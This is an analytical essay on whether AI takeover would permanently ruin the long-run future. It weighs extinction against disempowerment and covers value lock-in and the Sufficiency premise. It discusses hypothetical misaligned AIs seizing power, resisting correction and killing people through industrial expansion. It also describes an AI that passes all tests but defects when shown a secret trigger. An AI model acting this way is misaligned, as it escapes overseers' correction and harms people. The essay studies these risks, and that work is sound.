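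The drop is smaller if an AI's decision to seize power depends mainly on something other than its final aims. Forethought thinks it depends largely on whether the AI respects laws, property and human control. Developers might give an AI kind aims but fail to give it that respect. If good and bad AIs were equally likely to seize power, 80% of those that did would still have good aims. Partly for this reason, Forethought leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a human, who might be vengeful or sadistic.

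The same note gives a reason to expect future AIs to have worse values. Developers are running out of human text, so they increasingly train models on tasks such as programming, where a computer checks the result and no person judges how the model behaves. This rewards drives such as making progress every minute, keeping code tidy and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI that expanded into space with those drives might use much of the future for things of almost no value to us. Forethought still expects some kindness from other training to survive, and expects this to make the future much more valuable. It suggests that developers could make this more likely by training a programming model inside a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes be graded on how it treats them.

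## Human extinction and the loss of the future are different outcomes

An AI that kept some kindness from its training might spare everyone alive and still use the rest of the universe for things of no value. Whether people survive and whether the long-run future goes well are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | The long-run future is good | The long-run future is poor |
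|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | People and aligned AI settle other stars and live well there | An AI keeps some humans as a zoo keeps pandas, and turns everything else into paperclips |
| Humans die out | People choose to have no more children and leave the world to digital minds with rich, happy lives | An AI kills everyone and makes paperclips, or a plague kills everyone and nothing of value follows |

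People often draw conclusions about the value of the long-run future from arguments only about whether humans would survive. Some show that a misaligned AI would kill everyone and conclude that the future would be worthless, without asking what the AI would do next. Others show that an AI would have little reason to kill everyone and conclude that misalignment is a modest problem, although the AI might still take nearly everything that humanity could have used.

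### Would a takeover kill everyone?

An AI is probably more likely to cause extinction by destroying the conditions people need to live than by using the matter in their bodies for something else, although the second is the best-known reason to expect extinction. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an industrial expansion that boils the oceans or takes the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Everyone would die as a by-product unless the AI had some motive to keep people alive.

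The takeover itself might also be violent. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI would have a military reason not to leave "clever antagonists" behind it, especially ones who could build other AIs. Greenblatt expects a less powerful AI to kill more people, because it would be less sure of winning by other means. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill many people. But an AI might need human allies for a while, and mass killing would make them harder to keep.

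The main reply is that sparing people would take almost none of the available resources. MacAskill made this case in May 2026, in the comments on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). (Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.) He estimates that all of today's civilisation needs about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and that the species could survive on a tiny fraction of that. Energy use gives a similar figure, since humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶. MacAskill says an AI could use our atoms for something else, but "we're really not many atoms at all".

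On this view, some humans would survive if even a few of the AIs in power cared very slightly about keeping them. These AIs might feel concern or nostalgia, want to keep promises they made to get human help, or want people for scientific experiments. They might also expect some distant civilisation to reward them for sparing humans. MacAskill thinks that if humanity loses power, it has a more than 50% chance of surviving beyond 2100, and perhaps 80% or more.

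Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate, though he calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and considers three ways people might die.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| The AI wants to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
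| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if industry doesn't cause extinction |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average, including the cases of extinction |

To get the top row, he starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare people and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. Together, these give people about a 70% chance of being safe from industrial expansion. He raises this a little because the AI's motive might be strong, or it might not want to expand quickly. For the bottom row, he estimates that about 35% of people would die in the 75% of cases without extinction. Averaged over all cases, that is about a quarter of everyone alive, and the extinction cases add another quarter.

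Greenblatt's 75% chance of survival and MacAskill's 80% measure different things. Greenblatt looks 300 years beyond the takeover and counts people as dead if the AI rewires their minds or replaces them with digital copies against their will. MacAskill looks only as far as 2100. He also includes cases in which people lose power without a violent takeover, and he thinks that in most cases people would feel fairly content about it.

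Greenblatt's average of 50% could also be misleading. Linch, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, finds a death rate of around 35% implausible and thinks a takeover would more likely kill under 5% of people or over 95%. If so, the average reflects roughly equal chances of these two outcomes, and a takeover that kills about half of people is unlikely.

### Is a slight motive enough?

An AI that spared people would lose resources mostly through delay. It might have to move people into shelters before it wrecked the environment, or hold back its industry on Earth. Meanwhile, the expanding universe would carry more galaxies out of reach. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could ever use. Storing people as digital copies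 might reduce the loss to only about a trillionth.

Greenblatt allows that a slight motive to protect people could still fail. An impatient AI might care a great deal about a month's delay. Several AIs in an industrial race might each fear falling behind if they stopped to protect people. An AI might also never get round to it, just as human organisations seldom do well at small, easy tasks unrelated to their main work.

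An AI could also care a little about people without being willing to give up a small share of everything to spare them. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value for every person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses. To this AI, killing eight billion people is as bad as losing 8 million stars. The commenter meant this as a case in which the AI would spare everyone, and it would if the delay meant losing fewer than 8 million stars. But a billionth of 10²² stars is 10 trillion, and the AI would kill everyone to avoid losing that many.

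A slight motive is therefore safer if a large enough gain can't outweigh it. An AI might have a rule against killing, or might set aside a fixed share of its resources for minor aims, however many resources it acquired. Many people have motives like these, and few of them would kill the inhabitants of another planet to gain a galaxy, even if they could think of good uses for it.

The same commenter doubts that a misaligned AI would have even a slight motive to spare humans, and puts the chance at no more than 10–15%. Most of that chance comes from possible trade with aliens who care about humans, and only about 1% from concern that the AI acquired in training. The commenter reasons that if developers could instil a concern for people that survived extreme optimisation, they could probably also have prevented the takeover. A cruder version of that concern might lead the AI to run vast numbers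 of simulated humans who praise its work all day.

The commenter's reasoning is strongest against the hope that an AI would care about people in exactly the way they want. It is weaker against the hope that an AI would leave people alone, because an AI could lack respect for human control and still be reluctant to kill. An estimate of 1% seems too low given the humane preferences of current models, but 85% also seems hard to justify because those preferences might not outlast a takeover.

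### What survival would be worth

Suppose that an AI leaves people just enough resources to sustain today's civilisation and spends everything else on projects of no value. Humanity then has one part in ten trillion of the resources of one star system, out of about 10²² systems within reach, or roughly 10⁻³⁵ of the total. If value is proportional to the resources put to good use, this outcome is practically the same as extinction.

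On a bounded view, confining humanity to a reserve may lose almost no value, but only if the view's ceiling is low enough. On the earlier formula, x ÷ (x + 0.25) for x star systems, today's civilisation scores about 4 × 10⁻¹³, because it uses 10⁻¹³ of a star system. If x counts multiples of today's civilisation instead, the score rises to 0.8. Someone who finds a human reserve acceptable on a bounded view therefore has to believe that one planet of good lives already achieves most of the value that is possible.

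A more generous AI could get a high score even on the star-system version. To raise humanity's score to 0.5, it would have to leave people a quarter of the Sun's resources, or 2.5 trillion times what today's civilisation needs. That is one part in 4 × 10²² of what the AI controls, far less than it might already have given up through delay. But an AI might want people to exist without wanting them to prosper, so its willingness to keep them alive is weak evidence that it would leave them this much.

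All these scores assume that people on the reserve live well. An AI that kept them for experiments, or as curiosities, might give them lives with little freedom or purpose. Someone who thinks people must govern themselves to flourish would give even a comfortable reserve a lower score.

### Doom in an economic model

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first released in March 2025, model the choice between faster economic growth and the risk of doom. They start with the probability p₁ that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and the probability p₂ that it then takes over the main decisions. With probability p₃, it is misaligned from the start. If it is aligned, there is still a probability p₄ that it resists correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong. The total probability of doom is

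p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each of the four probabilities is 50%, the probability of doom is about 19%. Without such AI, growth continues much as before. If the AI arrives but doesn't take over, growth is faster, though slow human decisions still limit it. Only a takeover by an AI that is aligned and stays open to correction leads to what Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", in which the economy grows by perhaps 30% a year.

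They describe five ways for a takeover to go wrong:

- The AI cares about something other than people.
- Its goal leaves out something that people need, such as oxygen.
- Its goal includes something lethal, such as a new and addictive drug.
- Rapid growth has side effects that slowly become deadly, and the AI doesn't correct for them.
- The AI stops working after people have lost the ability to run the economy without it.

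Growiec and Prettner then imagine a planner who wants to maximise human welfare and must choose between this gamble and a world without a takeover, in which consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In their main case, welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption rises, and the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The planner accepts the gamble only if the risk of immediate doom is below 0.28%. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, and so has no ceiling, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. Even then, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate doom. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

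The 0.28% figure depends heavily on how well off people are assumed to be at the start. The published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive, which is surely an overestimate. At that level, welfare is already above 99% of its ceiling, so even explosive growth can add very little. If people now consume 100 times the minimum, the same calculation gives a tolerable risk of about 6%. This is still far below many experts' estimates of the risk from AI, but about twenty times the published figure.

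The model also treats extinction and permanent disempowerment as the same outcome. Growiec and Prettner define doom as either one, but in the calculation doom means everyone dies and welfare falls to zero. Welfare depends only on what people consume, so a world in which an AI ruled everything and kept human consumption at today's level forever would have more than 99% of the welfare of cornucopia in the main case. The 0.28% limit therefore applies to the risk of extinction, and is little help in deciding how much risk of disempowerment to accept.

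We can't learn much about the long-run future from the result either, because at a discount rate of 3%, welfare a thousand years from now gets a weight of about one part in ten trillion. Losing the other galaxies would therefore barely change the total welfare the planner calculates.

### An empty Earth or an expanding AI

A plague that killed every human and spared the rest of nature would leave the accessible resources unused, and somebody else might eventually use them well. MacAskill thinks another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while Earth remained habitable. The survival of apes and other intelligent animals would make this more likely. But his estimate seems slightly overconfident, because such a species has appeared only once in roughly four billion years of life on Earth. Civilisations from elsewhere might also eventually reach this part of the universe.

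A misaligned AI might take the resources before anyone else could, so it could do more damage to the long-run future than a plague that killed everyone, even if the AI killed nobody. Suppose that after the plague there is a 60% chance that somebody else uses the resources, and that their future would be worth 0.3 by our standards. The expected value of the future after the plague is then 0.18, compared with 0 if an AI takes over and makes only paperclips. But if the AI's own projects were worth 0.25, its takeover would be better for the long-run future than the plague.

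Which outcome is worse therefore depends on whether the AI or its possible replacements would build the better civilisation. Evolved creatures might be more likely than an AI to be conscious, as Soares expects of aliens. But they might also be cruel, and an AI trained on human culture might share more of our values than they would.

MacAskill thinks there is a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 will prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He counts AI as Earth-originating life, and thinks an AI that disempowered humanity would expand into space in essentially every case. He thinks it more likely than not that some event by 2100 will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation, although the chance is somewhat lower for changes that anyone could predict. Because he thinks there will almost certainly be a future, he sees AI safety as being about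 who guides it.

The 1% figure depends on nature surviving whatever kills humanity. One commenter asked whether it accounts for mirror life, meaning synthetic organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. If such organisms destroyed most animals and plants before anyone had built an AGI, another technological species would be much less likely to evolve. MacAskill's estimate therefore depends partly on the probability of that kind of disaster, which he doesn't estimate separately.

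Hutchinson still sees a reason to give extinction special attention, because the effects of preventing it continue indefinitely, while the effects of most attempts to influence the distant future fade within centuries. Ben Millwood replied that saving humanity now matters so much only if the risk of extinction later becomes very low and stays there, since otherwise people have only delayed extinction. Those who expect the risk to fall often point to space settlement, but that might preserve particular ideas and institutions just as well as it preserves the species.

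An argument has to explain why the loss it predicts would last, whatever the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki, distinguishes human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment. These outcomes can overlap, and disempowerment can happen gradually, without any disaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe, and a 30% chance that such a catastrophe leads to at least one of the three outcomes. That gives a 3% risk. If there is also a 4% chance that people permanently lose power without a catastrophe, the total is 7%, and someone who considered only catastrophes would miss more than half of it.

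Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence of terrible damage is not enough to establish extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so establishing extinction requires explaining why nobody could intervene, adapt or survive. Establishing irreversible collapse requires explaining why the survivors could never rebuild, and a long failure to rebuild would not prove that they never could. Establishing permanent disempowerment requires explaining why people could never regain influence over the AI systems to which they had given many decisions.

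## Would the outcome be permanent?

Suppose a misaligned AI rules the world for a century, after which people regain control and civilisation flourishes for as long as complex life can survive on Earth. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, puts that at about 500 million years, or five million centuries. The lost century would be one five-millionth of the future. Even if it were a thousand times as bad as an ordinary century is good, it would cancel only about one part in 5,000 of the future's value. That century might be the worst in history for the people who lived through it, but the argument is about the long-run future, which would keep nearly all its value.

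A takeover that was merely hard to reverse wouldn't be enough either. If people had a 1% chance of regaining control in each century, the AI's rule would last about 100 centuries on average, or 0.002% of the future. The chance would have to fall to about one in five million per century before the AI's rule took up most of the future, about 63% on average. Even a short reign could do lasting damage if the AI used up stars or let galaxies drift out of reach. Otherwise, Permanence requires rule that lasts for millions of years, and no human regime has lasted even 10,000.

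### How AGI could make values last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make such stability possible. They define lock-in as the point when the long-run form of some important feature of the future goes from notably uncertain to much more predictable. Ord's definition depends instead on whether anybody could still change the feature, so it excludes cases where rulers could change course but never will. Society can still change after lock-in. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence arrived, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but the long-run future could still depend on which country had become dominant.

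Finnveden and colleagues think that people with AGI could build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions and perhaps trillions of years, but they don't argue that anyone will. They assume only human-level AI, and their case has three steps.

The first step is to store the values without loss. Writing preserves some of what people valued, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understood its founders' aims and run it whenever a hard case arose. Digital copies don't fade, and the institution could keep them in so many places that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack would destroy them all.

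Redundancy also protects against small errors. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a record, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong about a given item. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two copies are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that a majority are wrong is about 0.001%, and with seven it is about one in three million.

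Majority voting among copies works much less well if their errors are correlated. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, but a tenth of that comes from a shared flaw that makes every copy wrong together. The chance of a wrong majority among three copies is then about 0.12%, and no number of extra copies will bring it below 0.1%. Random hardware faults are close to independent, so voting corrects them very well. But if an institution asks a thousand copies of the same AI for a moral judgement, they may all make the same mistake.

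The second step is to have AI systems pursue the stored values faithfully, and Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about this. An AI that runs anything has to keep learning, and its values may be hard to separate from its beliefs and habits, as human values seem to be. Learning could then change those values even if the hardware never makes an error.

An institution could limit this value drift by frequently resetting its AIs to a state it had tested. Where a job needed long experience, fresher copies could supervise the experienced one and stop it from doing anything disastrous. For an important decision, the institution could run many copies of the original AI, give them the facts and arguments in different orders so that their errors are less correlated, and let them discuss it and vote. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, compares this to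 a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the Constitution meant.

Some arguments might reliably turn the AIs against their original values. A cautious institution could train weak systems to recognise these arguments and shield everyone else from them, even if this led to some mediocre decisions. It could even halt all philosophy, or all technological progress, so that it never had to apply its values to a new situation. Even incoherent values might then survive, because nobody would examine them. But an institution that halted technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

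An AI might also pass every test and still be disloyal. For example, it could behave well until somebody showed it the prime factors of a particular huge number. The AI could easily check the factors, but finding them can be practically impossible, and testers who couldn't find them could never trigger the bad behaviour. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an AI closely whenever it receives an input of this kind, and using tools that reveal its internal reasoning. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for such tools could eventually develop AGI that was transparent enough.

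The third step is to prevent outside disruption. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already dominates the world's economy and armed forces. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. To stop human rebels or rival AIs, the institution could assign a loyal AI to watch each of them. The researchers cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for hardware that can probably match a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, so the cost might not remain an obstacle.

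They doubt that stability would require so much surveillance. The institution would mainly have to stop others from making weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power, or escaping to unclaimed parts of space. Their main uncertainty is about cybersecurity, since a single hack could do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in one with many.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that the institution might meet a stronger alien civilisation, that usable energy will eventually run out, and that some unforeseen physical event might disrupt the whole universe. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve that by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

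They discuss likelihood only briefly. If a society has a 1% chance per century of entering a state that it never leaves, the chance that it will have done so within 500 centuries is about 99%. This is a good reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually, but it doesn't show which state the society will enter. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) criticises writing on lock-in and the best futures for giving too little attention to institutional dynamics, since institutions can steer societies away from disaster as well as towards it. That seems a fair criticism of any argument that a tyrant will probably bring about lock-in just because one could.

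### Could a misaligned AI keep its own values?

People can lock in values of their choice only if they can give those values to an AI. The case for stable institutions therefore assumes that somebody has solved the alignment problem, at least for human-level AI, whereas the pessimistic half of the argument assumes that nobody solved it in time. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge the first assumption. They expect that a failure of alignment would probably end with misaligned AIs ruling the world, but they don't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after that.

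A misaligned AI that wanted to improve itself would face its own alignment problem. Each more capable successor might have slightly different values, and the AI would have reason to prevent this, because the successor would then use the universe for something else. It isn't obvious that the AI would succeed where human developers had failed.

An AGI trying to preserve its values would have some advantages. Once it had removed its rivals, it could spend centuries studying its own design, whereas human developers have to keep up with competitors. It could run experiments on exact copies of itself. Its successors' values would only need to be close enough to its own to make them better than the alternatives. It could also stop improving itself once it was strong enough to be secure, since human-level AI may be enough for lock-in. All of this is harder if several AIs share power and each fears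 falling behind, because they would then be in much the same race as their developers were.

Even if the AI's values drifted, its rule would not be a temporary setback. Drift wouldn't by itself return power to people, and it would have no particular tendency to move the AI's values towards human ones. The pessimistic half of the argument requires only that the future stays poor, not that it stays the same. If Fragility is true and only a few sets of values lead to a good future, an AI whose values wandered at random would spend nearly all its time with bad ones.

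Even if an AI's values drift, they might eventually stop changing. Suppose that in every million years there is a 1% chance that the AI reaches good values and decides to lock them in, and a 9% chance that it reaches worthless values and locks those in. The future then has a 10% chance of ending up good, since one lock-in in ten is a good one. If careful reflection tends to lead all minds to similar moral conclusions, the chance could be much higher. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this, and note that only institutions that refused to do some philosophy could then lock in widely different values.

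Someone who thinks alignment is close to impossible for anyone, even with unlimited time, should therefore be less sure that a misaligned AI's original goals would last. The claim that they would last fits better with the view that alignment is possible but takes longer than people will have. On that view, an AI that wasn't in a hurry could solve the problem even though people had run out of time.

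### Immortality, successors and the first settlers

MacAskill describes several other ways this century's events could have lasting effects, most of which don't depend on misaligned AI. One is that rulers might stop dying. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Historians disagree about how much the deaths of dictators have mattered to their regimes. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, in which the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer without ageing, presumably because so many lose power in other ways.

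Even mortal rulers could make their values last by designing the next generation. Most future minds will probably be digital, and whoever makes them will choose their values. A dictator could then do without secret police, because the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime. Values could also become permanent in a free society. Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones take up better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, well-meaning parents who built their own moral views into their children might end it. People might also edit their own minds. A religious believer, for example, could choose to be certain of a doctrine whatever the evidence.

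The first settlement of space could matter even more. If it is much easier to defend a star system than to conquer one, whoever arrives first can keep it indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour the groups most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, because the Sun emits enough energy in minutes or hours to launch small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, OscarD suggested that the values of the first missions to other galaxies might be hard to undo. Hutchinson replied that she expected later, faster probes to overtake the early ones, unless technology advanced so quickly that the first probes were already close to the fastest possible.

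Rulers could make their power permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its position for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk of failure changes from stage to stage. If every stage has a 10% chance of failing, the government is certain to fall eventually. It has about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which take about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of completing twenty, which take about 10 million. But if the risk halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that the government never falls is about 81%.

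One objection is that groups which lock in their values will lose to groups which keep changing, because evolution favours adaptation and firms and states that stop adapting tend to decline. One reply is that a group could keep the same final goal for a billion years while changing its technology, laws and strategy as often as it liked. Finnveden and colleagues add that if AI systems can pursue any goal equally well, a group's values will have little effect on how fast it grows, so competition won't favour some values over others.

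The objection still applies where values affect growth. Suppose a locked-in group holds 99% of all resources, and a rival that holds 1% grows 1% a year faster. The rival catches up in about 460 years. A head start is therefore worth little unless the leading group can stop the rival from growing, which is why Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution they describe is dominant. Selection could also end once every reachable star has an owner who can defend it, because a faster-growing group would have nowhere left to grow. Competition might then affect which values end up controlling the stars, but have little effect afterwards.

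### Would a good future last?

The optimistic half of the argument faces the opposite worry, that people might align AGI, build a wonderful civilisation and then lose it. Suppose there is a constant risk r in each century that something ends it. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, and the sum of all these chances is the expected number of further centuries:

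(1 − r) ÷ r.

At a risk of 20% per century, civilisation would last an average of 4 more centuries. At 1%, it would last 99. Even at 0.1%, it would last only 999, which is about 0.02% of the time that Earth may remain habitable.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses this model to challenge the common pair of beliefs that the risk of existential catastrophe is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Suppose people halve this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. If the risk was 20%, they add 10 percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. Survival is worth 5 centuries (this one and the 4 expected after it), so they gain half a century of value. If the risk was 2%, they add 1 percentage point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. In this model, eliminating all of this century's risk can never be worth more than one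 century, however long the future might have been.

Reducing this century's risk is worth more if later centuries are worth more than this one. Value might grow with the cube of time, for example, if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and about 75 billion times if it is 0.02%. Thorstad concludes that a pessimistic view of risk weakens the case for reducing it, because a more dangerous future is likely to be shorter, which leaves less to save.

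The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. If the risk becomes very low afterwards, a humanity that survives this period could last for a very long time. Thorstad grants that this could restore the astronomical value, provided that the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of the present century's value, assuming a risk of 20% per century until the danger passes.

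| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for this weekend only and the other for the whole year. The first has a 64% chance of living to Monday and should try hard to improve it. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

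The dispute is therefore about why the risk would fall so far. Thorstad finds the usual reasons weak. Humanity might become wiser and more united, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would care about at most twenty times as many people as those countries' governments do. That would help, but much less than the argument needs. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates this century's existential risk from all natural causes at about one in ten thousand, compared with a total of one in six. Settlement would also do little to protect against AI, since an AI that could take over Earth would have little trouble taking over a colony on Mars.

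Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people become richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but points out that it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks seem to come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. The argument also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they have seldom done.

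Thorstad deliberately sets aside one further reason, the one that matters most for this argument: AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. If Finnveden and colleagues are right about dominant institutions, aligned AGI could reduce the later risk to almost nothing, and the right-hand side of Thorstad's formula would become enormous. But people would have to create the same concentrated and nearly unremovable power that would make a bad outcome permanent. They might reduce this danger by letting the institution change only in ways they approve of, such as through voting or moral reflection, although a vote could also change it for the worse. Whether the institution's values would be good enough to deserve protection is a separate question.

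### How long the difference would last

A good future and a bad one can both be long, but the difference between them may not last. Tarsney considers an attempt to put the world into a better state when it would otherwise be in a worse one. The attempt has a lasting effect only if the better state tends to continue and the worse state would have continued too. An event that ends either state cancels the effect.

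Suppose that an aligned civilisation has a 0.01% chance per century of permanently losing its good values, and that a misaligned one has a 0.09% chance per century of acquiring them. The aligned civilisation would keep its values for about 10,000 centuries on average. But the advantage of starting out aligned would end if either change happened, and the combined chance of that is about 0.1% per century, so the advantage would last only about 1,000 centuries on average. People who argue that misaligned AI would ruin the future often discuss how long a good civilisation might survive, but pay less attention to how long a bad one would stay bad.

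Tarsney tests the idea with a choice between two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is research to prevent pandemics, aimed at avoiding human extinction. He counts the benefits of the research only from 1,000 years from now, and assumes that each year after that has the same chance, r, of an event that cancels the difference the research made. Where he is unsure of the facts, he chooses figures that make the research look worse.

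Thornley's *Summary* of the paper gives the values of r below which the research is the better choice. If humanity eventually spreads through space, so that its value grows with the cube of time, r must be below about 0.000135 per year, which means the difference has to last about 7,400 years on average. If humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, r must be below about 0.000000012, and the difference has to last over 80 million years. This second limit depends on the cautious figures. If the $1 million reduces the risk of extinction by at least one in ten billion, and a stable civilisation on Earth would support a hundred times as much value as today's, the limit rises to about 0.006 per year, and the difference has to last only 170 years on average.

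Allowing for uncertainty makes the research look far better. Suppose someone gives the model with growth through space a one in a thousand chance of being right. Within that model, they give a one in a thousand chance that r is at most one in a million per year, and a one in a million chance that the average star will support 10²⁵ lives at a time. The research is then worth more than a hundred billion times as much as the health programme. If those chances are independent, nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a one in a trillion chance of happening. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the distant future may depend on whether people should base decisions on such tiny probabilities, which many doubt.

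The argument about AGI can avoid this difficulty if permanent lock-in is reasonably likely, say 10%. But someone who puts the chance of lock-in at one in a billion is still relying on a tiny probability, even if they think a takeover itself is quite likely.

### Do most effects wash out?

Hutchinson gives extinction special attention because she thinks most other effects "wash out" within centuries. That reason also counts against Permanence, and the poor record of long-range forecasting supports it. She doubts that extreme concentration of power is a comparably important risk, but she isn't sure how far to trust this intuition. Superintelligence might change the world so much that past failures are a poor guide, and immortality would remove one of the things that used to bring dictators down. But new technology has often upset the balance of power, and AI would bring a lot of it very quickly.

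MacAskill responds by comparing history to a roulette wheel. While the wheel spins, nobody can predict where the ball will land, but it always comes to rest. Similarly, a turbulent past is compatible with a stable future if the causes of turbulence are about to end. Rulers have lost control because they died, their successors disagreed with them, rivals defeated them or new technology disrupted the balance of power. AGI could remove each of these causes, including the last once people or machines had invented everything worth inventing. The comparison doesn't show how soon history would settle, and an intelligence explosion might make it more turbulent first.

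MacAskill also points out that the objection about washing out applies to AI takeover as well as to the lock-in of human values. A misaligned AI would probably build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who thinks that preventing an AI takeover predictably improves the distant future must accept that something other than extinction can have lasting effects. Even extinction isn't a perfect case of lock-in, because another species might rebuild civilisation. If none did, MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe.

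MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. If the future now had equal chances of being worth 0 or 1, such a fall could mean that by 2100 the chance of the good outcome had moved from 50% to either 79% or 21%. This is a large change, but it leaves the outcome far from settled. He also expects most of the reduction to come from events other than extinction or AI takeover, such as a human dictatorship or the division of space. If he is right, Permanence is plausible enough to take seriously, but alignment is only one of several things that could have permanent effects.

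Good and bad outcomes may also differ in how easily they last. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept that values could become locked in, but doubt that concern for the distant future would be one of them while people favour themselves and those close to them so strongly. They also argue that it is easier to harm than to benefit, so accidents and side effects tend to be harmful. A ruler who wanted only to stay in power would have a fairly simple thing to preserve, while a good civilisation might have to preserve many things at once and still be able to correct its mistakes.

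## Would aligned AGI bring about a flourishing future?

The premise called Sufficiency is that an AGI which competently pursues what its intended beneficiaries want will bring about a very good future. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad distinguish the technical problem of making AI act on an intended set of values from the normative problem of choosing those values. Sufficiency depends on how people solve the normative problem, which Dale and Saad say has received relatively little attention. With AGI's help, a society might keep the same values for millions of years, which would be good only if the values are good.

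An AGI might be aligned with its operator (the person or organisation that gives it instructions), with humanity's present wishes, or with humanity's values-on-reflection, which are what people would value after learning more and thinking for longer. Suppose most people want cheap meat, but would be appalled by factory farming if they thought about it long enough. An AGI aligned with a meat company would build more factory farms, and one aligned with humanity's present wishes might do the same, but one aligned with humanity's values-on-reflection would close them.

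Sufficiency is true almost by definition for an AGI that competently pursues values-on-reflection, if a good future is simply one that people would endorse after thinking it through as well as they could. The premise can still fail if people would disagree after reflection, or if there are moral truths that their reflection would miss. For an AGI aligned with its operator, Sufficiency means that whoever controls the AGI wants something very good for the world, which is doubtful. Present wishes fall in between, since most people want health, freedom and peace but have never considered how to use the resources of a galaxy.

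It is easy to switch alignment targets without noticing. Someone might cite AI systems that follow instructions well as evidence that alignment is going well, then describe the wonderful future an AGI would create by acting on humanity's deepest values. But following instructions is evidence of alignment with a system's operators, and that future depends on alignment with the values humanity would hold on reflection.

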